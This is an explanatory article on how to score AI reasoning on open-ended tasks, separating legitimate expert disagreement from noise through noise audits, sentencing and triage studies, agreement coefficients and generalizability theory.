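# Telling legitimate disagreement from unreliability when scoring AI reasoning on open-ended tasks

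## Why a spread of answers is hard to score

An open-ended question has more than one acceptable answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many such questions in medicine, law and business. A model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs, meaning two answers from the same model to the same question under the same settings, can end in different recommendations. Competent professionals also disagree on these questions. Anyone scoring a model's reasoning therefore has to distinguish legitimate disagreement, in which each answer holds up when its facts and reasoning are competently checked, from unreliability.

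### Where a single key fails

Most tests of AI models avoid the problem by fixing one correct answer per question, called the key, and measuring accuracy as the share of a model's answers that match it. This works for arithmetic and most exams, but much of what people ask a chatbot has more than one valid answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started with 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 and used another model to sort them by whether they allow one valid response or several, which gave 8,817 closed requests and 26,070 open-ended ones. More than half of the open-ended requests were for creative writing, so these figures overstate how often a reasoning task lacks a key. Still, about 23% of the open-ended requests called for analysis or interpretation.

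Sometimes correct answers differ only in how they are written. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that a free-text medical answer can vary in terminology, order and detail and still be correct, so a program that compares strings of text will reject good answers. A competent grader, whether a person or a model, can recognize those answers as correct, but can't fix an answer key that picks one of several defensible answers and counts the rest as errors. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of 413 questions that experienced professionals wrote from cases they had worked on, assumes that such tasks have no single perfect answer. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) reports that some problems in life cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal, have no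 gold standard, only an argument that is clear and appropriate in its context.

A common workaround is to have experts vote and treat the majority answer as correct. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) did this for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Three physicians read each case and answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient needed to see a clinician in person, and the majority answer became the correct label. Physicians matched that label 90.5% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time.

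When three physicians vote on a yes-or-no question and the majority sets the key, a physician can miss the key only by being outvoted two to one. If the physicians' score comes from the same three readings that made the key, each split produces one miss in three readings, so a miss rate of 9.5% implies that the physicians split on roughly 28% of the decisions. Each dissent counts as an error, whether or not the dissenter had a good reason. GPT-4o's small lead means that it agreed with the majority slightly more often than the average physician did, which doesn't show that its clinical judgment was better.

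Some benchmarks instead accept more than one answer to a question. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 60 triage cases, half of which have two acceptable answers, and either one earns full credit. This penalizes legitimate disagreement less, but someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable.

### Bias, noise, reliability and validity

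Errors of judgment come in two kinds. Bias is the average error: a judge whose estimates run too high across many cases is biased. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the relation between them in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. One doctor always prescribes 14, which gives a bias of 4 and no noise. Another prescribes 6 half the time and 14 the other half, which gives no bias and a noise of 4. Both doctors have a mean squared error of 16.

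A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that the result captures what the measurement is for. For example, a doctor who always prescribes the same wrong treatment is perfectly reliable but not valid.

A study of medical advice shows that a model's answers can become much more consistent while staying wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and had it choose among ten actions that ran from rest to calling an ambulance. The urgent set paired patient profiles with dangerous symptoms in 24 cases, such as a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement. Harada ran the model at a high randomness setting and again at zero. With one version of the prompt, the average share of runs that gave the most common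 answer rose from 0.44 at the high setting to 0.91 at zero, but at both settings 100% of the answers fell below the minimum acceptable urgency. For the headache, the usual recommendation at zero was self-care. The prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, and Harada set the acceptable range from the triage literature without a panel of clinicians, so the study does not measure the best medical advice the model could give.

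The same gap appears on questions with answer keys. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in every sample. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same models and measured how often two wrong answers to a problem matched. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard four-option science test, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the result is not an argument against using it. But it gives users less reason to ask several times and trust the answer that keeps returning, as many do, especially on open-ended tasks, where there is no key to check that answer against.

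Variation, however, can be measured without an answer key. Kahneman tells Nesterak that a noise audit does this by having interchangeable professionals judge the same case. It is harder to decide which variation is unwanted, and therefore noise. Kahneman has in mind an organization that wants to speak with one voice, and he says that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. The research group TRAC similarly says in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that differences between judges do not in themselves prove unwarranted disparity. Deciding how much of a measured spread is noise therefore also requires an argument about what the answers are for.

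### Disagreement over answers and over grades

Studies of expert disagreement measure two different things. Answer disagreement occurs when experts, or runs of a model, give different answers to the same question. Grade disagreement occurs when graders give different scores to the same answer.

Sentencing research measures how much judges disagree on the same case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) had fifty federal judges pass sentence from identical case files. In one case the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more, and twelve gave 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less. In 16 of the 20 representative cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison.

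AI benchmarks with expert graders mostly measure disagreement over grades. In HealthBench, for example, OpenAI's large test of medical conversations, physicians read a model's answer and mark whether it meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these marks and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

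That 22.5% measures how often physicians disagreed about a grade, not how often they would advise a patient differently. Two physicians may prefer different courses of action and both accept "see a doctor within 24 hours" as a sound reply. Or both would send the patient to the emergency department, but one passes a reply that leaves this advice until its last paragraph and the other fails it. Nor can we infer disagreement about grades from different answers. If one judge gave a sentence of 8 years and another gave 12, we can't tell from the sentences alone whether the first might regard the second's as reasonable or as an outrage.

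In HealthBench, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where physicians, in a separate consensus process, had tagged the conversation as missing context or ambiguously phrased, against 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4%, even though physicians' own advice would be expected to diverge in those cases. Graders may be able to agree that a reply handled an open question well without agreeing on what they would have done themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed only grades, so this remains a guess, and the tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

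### A triage example

In a hypothetical case, a patient sends a message describing symptoms, and the reply must recommend one of four options: home care, a doctor within a week, a doctor within 24 hours, or the emergency department now. Twenty physicians each answer the message once, and three AI systems each answer it in twenty runs.

| Answer | 20 physicians | System A, 20 runs | System B, 20 runs | System C, 20 runs |
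|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Doctor within a week | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Doctor within 24 hours | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Emergency department now | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

It isn't obvious which system is best. Accuracy against the physicians' most common answer favors System B, which gives that answer every time. But if the six physicians who chose the emergency department had noticed something real, System B misses it in every run. System A gives each answer exactly as often as the physicians did, but its spread comes from one system answering twenty times, not from twenty people answering once each. A patient who sends it the same message twice may get "within a week" and then "emergency department now". System C recommends home care in four runs, which looks bad because no physician did. But if 5% of physicians would recommend it, a panel of twenty would still include none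 of them about a third of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Counts of each answer cannot show whether a spread reflects legitimate disagreement or unreliability, because they do not record why an answer was chosen. The same spread could come from slips, chance in sampling, missing information, an ambiguous question, or different weights on risks and values. Several of these appear together in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025), which put four hospital decisions to six models, five times each. The study picked decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and clinicians are known to differ. The models did not all agree on any of the four, and some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs.

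A slip is a mistake of fact or reasoning, and it may not show in the final answer. One of the four decisions was whether to discharge a patient whose creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen slightly overnight. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharge in all five runs and consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Two other models usually gave the same advice, reasoning that the rise might be an early warning. Anyone who looked only at the recommendations would have grouped all three models together.

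Models sample their words, so their answers vary partly by chance, and a small number of runs can exaggerate or hide that variation. A model that gives one of two answers 80% of the time will split three to two in about a quarter of five-run sets. So a consistency of 0.6, the lowest that Landon and colleagues observed, does not establish that a model was close to undecided.

When a case description leaves out information, several answers can be right, each for a different patient who fits the description. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) included a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in the chest. The correct urgency depended on whether she had trouble breathing at rest or only when active, which the case description did not mention. The researchers dropped this case and four others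 like it, and suggested that a range of acceptable levels might be more useful than a single one. Real patients' messages have similar gaps. When annotators sorted online inquiries for *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), many of their disagreements were between self-care and a scheduled visit, or between a scheduled visit and urgent review. Those choices often depend on severity or history that the patient left out. A careful respondent may therefore decline to pick a single level. Some of the free-text replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected were conditional, recommending the emergency room for blood pressure above one limit and a clinic visit below it. Under a four-answer scheme, the grader has to turn such a reply into a single choice.

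An ambiguous question leaves the task unclear, even to someone who knows everything about the patient. The answer "a doctor within 24 hours" might mean the ideal time or the latest safe one. On a Saturday night it may in practice mean the emergency department, so two physicians with the same plan could choose different answers.

Finally, people can agree on every fact and still weigh the outcomes differently. In another of the hospital cases, a patient with heart failure had a hemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. The models that recommended transfusion relied on the threshold, while those that recommended waiting emphasized the risk of fluid overload. In the triage example, suppose two physicians put the chance of a true emergency at 5%. If a missed emergency is *k* times as bad as a needless trip to the hospital, sending the patient to the emergency department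 makes sense when 0.05 × *k* exceeds 0.95, that is, when *k* is above 19. A physician who sets *k* at 10 will choose a slower option, and one who sets it at 50 will choose the emergency department. Neither has made an error of fact or arithmetic.

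## Noise and how a noise audit measures it

Two physicians who weigh a missed emergency differently may both reason correctly, but the advice a patient gets then depends on which of them reads the message. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is about this kind of variation across a group's judgments, which they call system noise. They use "judge" for anyone who makes such a judgment, whether in a courtroom or an insurance office.

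### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Mean squared error is the sum of bias² and noise². Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary on the book for cancer doctors, give the equation that divides the noise further:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from differences between the judges' averages, because some are harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise is what remains after we remove those averages, as when a judge who is lenient on the whole comes down hard on fraud. The book splits pattern noise in the same way:

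pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

If the same judge saw the same case again, the stable part would recur but occasion noise would not, because occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure.

Suppose three judges sentence the same three defendants, in years of prison:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
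| Judge B | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Judge C | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Case average | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

System noise is calculated one case at a time and then averaged. In case 1 the sentences are 0, 1 and 1 years from their average of 3, so the mean squared distance is 2/3. It is 8/3 in case 2 and 2/3 in case 3, so the average across the three cases is 4/3. Level noise is the mean squared distance of the judges' averages, in the right-hand column, from the overall average. Those averages are 5, 6 and 7, and the overall average is 6, so level noise is 2/3.

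Pattern noise is measured by how far each sentence differs from the one predicted by the case average and the judge's usual severity. Judge A is a year more lenient than average, so the predictions are 2, 5 and 8. Judge A gave 3, 4 and 8, which differ from the predictions by +1, −1 and 0. The differences are −1, 0 and +1 for Judge B, and 0, +1 and −1 for Judge C. The squares of all nine differences sum to 6, so their average, the pattern noise², is 6/9, or 2/3. The two parts add up to the system noise² of 4/3, whose square root is about 1.15 years. Judge B's severity is exactly average, but Judge B still adds to the noise by giving the most lenient sentence in case 1 and the harshest in case 3.

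None of this required knowing the right sentence for any case. If we knew that the right sentences were 2, 5 and 8 years, the bias would be one year in every case and the mean squared error would be 1 + 4/3. When bias differs between cases, we have to apply the equation to each case and then average. Otherwise a court that was two years too harsh on robbers and two years too lenient on fraudsters would seem to have no bias.

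Three judges and three cases are too few to describe a whole court. A judge who has given only three sentences can look harsh because of pattern noise that has not averaged out. The usual statistical correction for this lowers level noise² to 0.5 and raises pattern noise² to 1.5. Dividing that 1.5 further would require repeat judgments, since each judge saw each case only once. Suppose the judges sentenced the same defendants again some months later, and each new sentence differed from the old one by a year. Half the mean squared difference estimates occasion noise², so occasion noise² would be 0.5, leaving 1.0 for the stable patterns.

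### Running an audit

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a *Harvard Business Review* article that preceded the book, compares an audit without an answer key to looking at bullet holes in a wall after someone has erased the target. We can't tell how far the shots were from the bull's-eye, but if they are widely scattered, they can't all have been close.

The article describes audits at two financial services organizations, one with about 70 participants and the other with about 50. Managers first wrote several realistic case files like those their staff handled. Kahneman and colleagues recommend having respected insiders do this, because executives are more likely to accept an unpleasant result from a study they regard as their own. Employees spent about half a day on two to four cases, putting a dollar amount on each as they normally would. To prevent leaks, everyone worked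 on the same day, and the organizers did not say the study was about reliability.

The judgments in a noise audit have to be independent. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony says that when three people forecast inflation and the boss speaks first, the other two drift toward the boss's number. Kahneman adds that a case conference, where colleagues meet to discuss a problem, would be an ideal audit if everyone first judged the material alone. But usually one person prepares the case, which gives the others something to agree with.

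To isolate occasion noise, an auditor has to show the judges the same cases again later, preferably without the judges recognizing them. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% on average between two separate days. (*Noise*, Collins's blog post about the article, gives 71% as the median.) The two financial audits each took a single day, so they could not measure occasion noise, because an employee who was gloomy only that day would have looked the same as one who is always gloomy.

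The article reports a noise index for each case. The index for a pair of employees is the difference between their amounts divided by the average of the two, and the index for the case is the average over all possible pairs. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the index for that pair is 55%.

The index and the noise equations can rank the same cases differently. In the sentencing table, cases 1 and 2 both have an index of 45%, although squared noise is four times as large in case 2. Cases 1 and 3 have the same squared noise, but case 3 has an index of 15%. A percentage makes sense for premiums, because a gap of $1,000 matters more on a small policy than on a large one. It makes less sense for prison, because an extra year is just as long whether it is added to a short sentence or a long one. The index also doesn't separate level noise from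 pattern noise. To do that, the auditor needs the same people's judgments of several cases.

### The insurance figures

The pair of premiums illustrates the best-known noise audit. *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* (Insurance Thought Leadership) reports that in 2015 Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters, the employees who set premiums, at a large insurance company. Executives expected a difference of about 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) cites the book's finding that the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among the company's claims adjusters. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was also 10%.

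The 55% is the median gap between two underwriters pricing the same case, though Insurance Thought Leadership describes it as the gap between the high and low prices. Forty-eight underwriters can form 1,128 pairs on a single case, and half of all pairs differed by more than 55%, so the gap between the lowest and highest quotes must have been wider.

The 2016 article gives different numbers. At the organization with about 70 participants, the index averaged 48% over six cases and ranged from 34% to 62%. At the one with about 50, it averaged 60% over four cases and ranged from 46% to 70%. Executives at both had expected 5% to 10%. The article's averages are higher than the book's medians, 60% against 55% and 48% against 43%, perhaps partly because a few very large differences pull an average above the median. The group of about 50 may well be the 48 underwriters, but the article doesn't name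 the organizations or the employees' jobs, so the two publications may describe separate audits.

At both organizations, the differences were several times what executives expected, and experience didn't reduce them. Among people with at least five years on the job, the average index was 46% at the first organization and 62% at the second. Sibony described a similar result to McKinsey Quarterly. Analysts at an investment firm valued a company from the same accounts, using supposedly the same methods, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

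### Two studies of federal judges

Studies of sentencing show more about the parts of noise because the same judges sentenced many of the same cases. For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues interviewed 264 federal district judges in late 1979 and based their main analysis on 208 of them. Each judge sentenced sixteen hypothetical offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters, and could choose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine. The case cards gave only seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, which the researchers varied systematically to work out the effect of each.

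| Part of the sentence | Differences between cases | Judges' average levels | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison time | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

For prison time, the 21% is level noise, and most of the 34% is pattern noise. Judges' different reactions to single facts made up 22.8 percentage points of the 34%, and 11.7 of those points came from the type of crime, because judges disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with robbery. Clancy and colleagues include the effects of case facts on one another in the rest of the 34%, which also contains any occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once. Pattern noise therefore accounted for between 23% and 34% of the variation in prison time, compared with 21% for level noise. For fines, the largest interaction came from judges giving different weight to the money lost,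 which explained 36% of the variation, almost as much as the judges' average levels.

These shares depend heavily on how the researchers recorded the judges' answers. Clancy and colleagues also combined prison, supervision and fine into a single severity score, using each judge's own ratings of how severe various sentences were. On that score, the judges' levels accounted for 65% of the variation and the cases for 20%. Three years in prison seems harsher to some judges than to others, so two judges can agree about the gravity of a crime and still impose different terms.

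In the Second Circuit study, where fifty judges worked from the same files, level noise was a smaller part of the problem. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in each of thirteen cases from harshest to most lenient. Many judges moved between the harsh and lenient ends of the ranking instead of staying near one. Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle, and 26 of those were among the ten harshest in at least one case and the ten most lenient in another. One judge gave the second harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another. The published average ranks imply that a judge's overall severity explains a little under a fifth of the variation in rank.

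Research on real court sentences tends to miss pattern noise. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare the judges' average sentences, but a judge who is harsh on some crimes and lenient on others may have an ordinary average. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* (2015) reviews these comparisons and studies that gave judges identical cases. It finds that before sentencing guidelines, a judge's average typically differed from the overall average by 10% to 26%. In the best studies with identical cases, the standard deviation of the sentences was 30% to 60% of the mean. The use of different statistics is not enough to explain the gap.

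Hypothetical cases also have weaknesses. Judges probably take less care when nobody will go to prison, and a few in the Second Circuit study returned unlawful sentences. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. But every judge read the same report on the defendant, so the study left out the disparity that differences between probation officers would add in real courts. Clancy's short cards left judges to imagine the rest of the case, and they may have imagined it differently. The time someone serves can also differ from the sentence. In the case where sentences ran from 3 to 20 years, the defendant would have become eligible for parole after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months.

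Neither study gave a judge the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the pattern noise was stable. Clancy and colleagues concluded from this that the real disparity was probably larger than they had measured. That is true of a judge's inconsistency across many sittings, but when each judge sentences each case only once, the spread already includes occasion noise.

### From judges to models

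Kahneman and colleagues recommend replacing human judgment with formulas where possible, because a formula always returns the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its words can return different outputs for the same input, so it is a reasonable subject for a noise audit. In that audit, each question serves as a case, each model or prompt as a judge, and each run as an occasion.

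Researchers have applied this scheme to models that grade or rate text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from seven AI providers gave the same texts. On average, 34.4% of the variation came from differences between the texts, 33.4% from some providers scoring higher overall than others, and 32.2% from everything else. Like Clancy's interactions, the last share combines the models' particular reactions to particular texts with random variation.

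Level noise does the most damage when a benchmark uses a single model as its grader. *CyclicJudge* (2026) examined this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. Individual scores varied most from question to question, but averaging over the 80 questions reduces that variation. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of the grader's severity, because the same grader scores every question. With one grader and one answer per question, differences in severity between graders made up more than 94% of the variance in the overall benchmark score.

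Occasion noise is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because an auditor can start each run without any memory of the previous answer. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing model graders, scores each original item several times before changing its wording, so users can tell whether the new wording moved the score by more than repetition alone would. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, reports that the standard deviation between three grading models was two to four times that of one model over ten runs. The noise equations add squared standard deviations, and on that scale the variation between models was roughly 5 to 17 times as large.

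Differences between AI models don't affect users the way differences between human judges do. An insurance customer gets whichever underwriter is available, so the outcome depends partly on chance. Someone who uses one chatbot is exposed only to chance variation between runs of the same model. For that person, the model's usual severity and its stable reactions to particular cases are part of its bias. An audit across five models can therefore find a lot of system noise that no individual user experiences. If all five models are wrong in the same way, the audit will find no system noise despite their errors.

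Prompts are also an imperfect substitute for judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats variation between prompts as random error only if the prompts all measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and scoring. "What should this patient do?" and "What is the safest thing for this patient to do?" don't measure the same thing, so a model that answers them differently may still be consistent.

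Repeated runs of the same model can differ for reasons other than random word sampling. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had model graders check the same 200 proofs in four separate runs. The service used to reach the models can route requests to different companies hosting the same model, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from sampling rather than a change of host. Auditors can reduce this problem by fixing the host as well as the model.

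When a model grades another model's answers, both models add noise to the scores. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separated the two sources by collecting three answers to each question from each model and grading each answer three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answers as between gradings of the same answer. Grading one answer nine times would have measured only the grader's noise.

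### Should judges be interchangeable?

Kahneman and Sibony think the judges should be interchangeable, so they regard the variation that an audit finds as unwanted. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony gives the example of a patient who gets two different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Kahneman says in the same interview that court judges should give identical sentences in identical cases. Sibony's argument doesn't support this, because a patient either has a disease or doesn't, whereas no comparable fact makes an eight-year sentence right and a ten-year sentence wrong.

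The premise is most plausible for insurance. Underwriters at one company work toward the same goal, and a bad premium costs the company money, through lost customers if it is too high or unprofitable policies if it is too low. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organization what it would cost to value a $100,000 case at $115,000 or at $85,000. Over a year's cases, their estimates added up to billions of dollars, which makes it hard for an underwriter to justify pricing policies by a personal philosophy.

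Judges in the United States did have such a defense, because until the 1970s they were largely free to choose their own theory of punishment and apply it within wide legal limits. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with some of their sentences, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer prison terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate gave shorter ones. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalizing. But Partridge and Eldridge also thought their data were consistent with every judge having a rational explanation for his sentences, as long as the explanations differed. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the differences an audit measures as a malfunction, because they reflect a disagreement about values that the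 law allowed.

Defenders of discretion also argue that uniform rules make sentences worse. The federal guidelines of 1987 relied mainly on the seriousness of the offense and the offender's criminal history, and gave judges little room to consider other relevant factors. Justice Harry Blackmun expressed this objection in a 1994 death penalty case, writing that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness."

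*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* tests that claim with a simulation. It assumes an ideal sentence for a set of equivalent cases and spreads the judges' sentences around it, so that without guidelines the judges are right on average, which favors Blackmun. The simulation then adds guidelines that narrow the spread but shift its center away from the ideal. Under plausible conditions, sentences were often closer to the ideal with the guidelines than without them. The error equation shows why. If judges have no bias and a noise of 4 years, their mean squared error is 16. If guidelines cut the noise to 2 years, noise contributes only 4, so the guidelines can introduce a bias of up to about 3.5 years before the total error exceeds 16.

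It is less certain whether guidelines narrow the spread this much in practice. Studies of randomly assigned cases have produced conflicting results on how differences between judges changed when the federal guidelines came in. There is clearer evidence from three federal districts about what happened after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. The average distance between a judge's mean sentence and the overall mean was 4.6 months before the ruling, 6.2 months after it, and 9.0 months after two rulings in 2007 gave judges still more discretion.

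The argument from equal treatment doesn't require each case to have one ideal sentence, so it can persuade people who reject the simulation for assuming one. Partridge and Eldridge define disparity as a departure from the principle that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets 8 years and the other 12, nobody can justify the difference to the person serving 12 when it results from the chance assignment of judges, even if each judge can justify the sentence they gave.

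A spread of answers can therefore be both legitimate disagreement and noise. If a clinic's model tells one patient to see a doctor within a week and sends another with the same symptoms to the emergency department, a physician might accept both replies. The clinic would still have reason to object to the difference, because it owes the two patients the same care. But a lawyer who asks the model for several ways to argue a case would probably want the answers to differ.

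## What agreement coefficients measure and what they miss

A noise audit reports variation in the units of the judgment, such as dollars or years in prison. Studies of graders more often report an agreement coefficient, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Coefficients make it easier to compare studies that use different scales, but they don't show why graders disagreed, and they depend on the answers being graded as well as on the graders.

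### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 70 | 11 |
| Grader 1 fails | 11 | 8 |

They agree on 78 answers, so percent agreement is 78%. But two graders who never read the answers would also agree often if both passed most of them. Cohen's kappa, which suits two graders and a fixed set of categories, corrects for this:

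κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Each grader passes 81 answers. By chance, both would pass 0.81 × 0.81 = 65.6% of the answers and both would fail 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6%, so the expected agreement is 69.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.29.

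Kappa is low mainly because fails are rare. If the graders had both passed 39 answers, both failed 39 and disagreed on the other 22, with each grader failing 11 of those, percent agreement would still be 78%, but expected agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.56. Kappa can even be negative if each grader fails five answers out of 100 but never the same ones. They then agree on 90% of the answers, and kappa is about −0.05. Percent agreement and kappa measure different things, so one can be high while the other is low, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats as a paradox. At least one grader failed 30 of the 100 answers in the table, and both failed only 8 of those. That low overlap should worry anyone who needs graders to find bad answers, and it isn't apparent from the 78%. Someone who wants to know how often a second grader would change a grade needs the 22%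 disagreement rate, which can't be worked out from kappa alone.

Model graders produce the same pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases in which models grading the safety of answers agreed on a high percentage of them, while the chance-corrected coefficients were near zero or negative. It recommends reporting both percent agreement and the coefficients.

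Kappa also detects level noise poorly. Suppose Grader 1 passed the answer in all 22 splits, for a total of 92 passes to Grader 2's 70. Percent agreement would stay at 78%, and kappa would rise to 0.34, even though Grader 2 would now be plainly harsher. Comparing the two pass rates would reveal the difference.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

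α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if all the grades were pooled and assigned to the answers at random. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades. It also works with numerical scales, because the researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences, a 9 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 9 against a 2 counts as 49. In the pass-fail example, where every disagreement counts the same, alpha is also about 0.29.

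The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores when the same graders score every answer. It divides the variance of the scores into differences between answers, differences between the graders' average levels, and a residual. The version for absolute agreement is:

ICC = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_graders + σ²_residual)

In the earlier example of three judges and three defendants, the statistically corrected values were 0.5 for level noise², 1.5 for pattern noise² and 8.5 for the variance between cases. The absolute ICC is therefore 8.5 / 10.5, or 0.81. The consistency ICC leaves out level noise and is 8.5 / 10, or 0.85. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute ICC shows that some graders score systematically higher than others.

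Software offers still more versions of the ICC. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten, some for a single rater and some for an average of several. Averaging three judges' scores divides the noise variance by three, which raises the ICC in the example to 0.93. A reader who sees "ICC = 0.93" therefore needs to know whether it describes one judge's scores or the panel's average.

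The ICC depends on how much the cases differ, much as kappa depends on how many answers fail. Suppose the same judges, with the same noise, sentenced three defendants whose average sentences were 5, 6 and 7 years instead of 3, 6 and 9. The variance between cases would fall from 8.5 to 0.5 and the ICC from 0.81 to 0.20. Yet each defendant's sentence would still vary by the same number of years depending on which judge heard the case.

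### Generalizability theory

The residual in an ICC still mixes a grader's stable reactions to particular answers with random variation. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variance into as many sources as the design of a study allows. When several graders score the same answers on several occasions, the sources are:

total variance = answers + graders + occasions + answer × grader + answer × occasion + grader × occasion + residual

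The answer × grader part of the variance, for instance, is large if one grader dislikes cautious answers and another likes them. A generalizability study estimates each part, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. The prediction relies on the fact that averaging over several graders shrinks the effect of everything that varies between graders, while averaging repeated scores from one grader shrinks only the effect of what varies between repeats.

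A large audit of essay graders from August 2026 shows what this means in practice. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national secondary school exam. The variance divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their prompts | 60.2% |
| Graders' average levels | 16.7% |
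| Graders' stable reactions to particular prompts and essays | 15.3% |
| Variation between repeats | 7.8% |

The last three rows are level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. If we want the score itself to be right, and not just the ranking of the essays, all three count as error. One score from one model then has a reliability of 0.60. Averaging three scores from the same model raises it only to 0.63, and no number of repeats would raise it above 0.65. Averaging one score from each of three different models gives 0.82 with the same number of calls. These figures treat the twelve models as a sample of the graders someone might use. Sunkavalli selected the essays to cover the range of human scores, and a different mix of essays would change the figures.

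The same holds for human raters. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, each of 299 students had three raters, who each assessed the student twice in a clinical setting. Differences between students accounted for 23% of the variance, raters for 59% and occasions for 18%. Adding another rater improved reliability far more than a second visit from the same rater, which added little. The raters differed from student to student, so the 59% combines their general severity with their reactions to the particular student.

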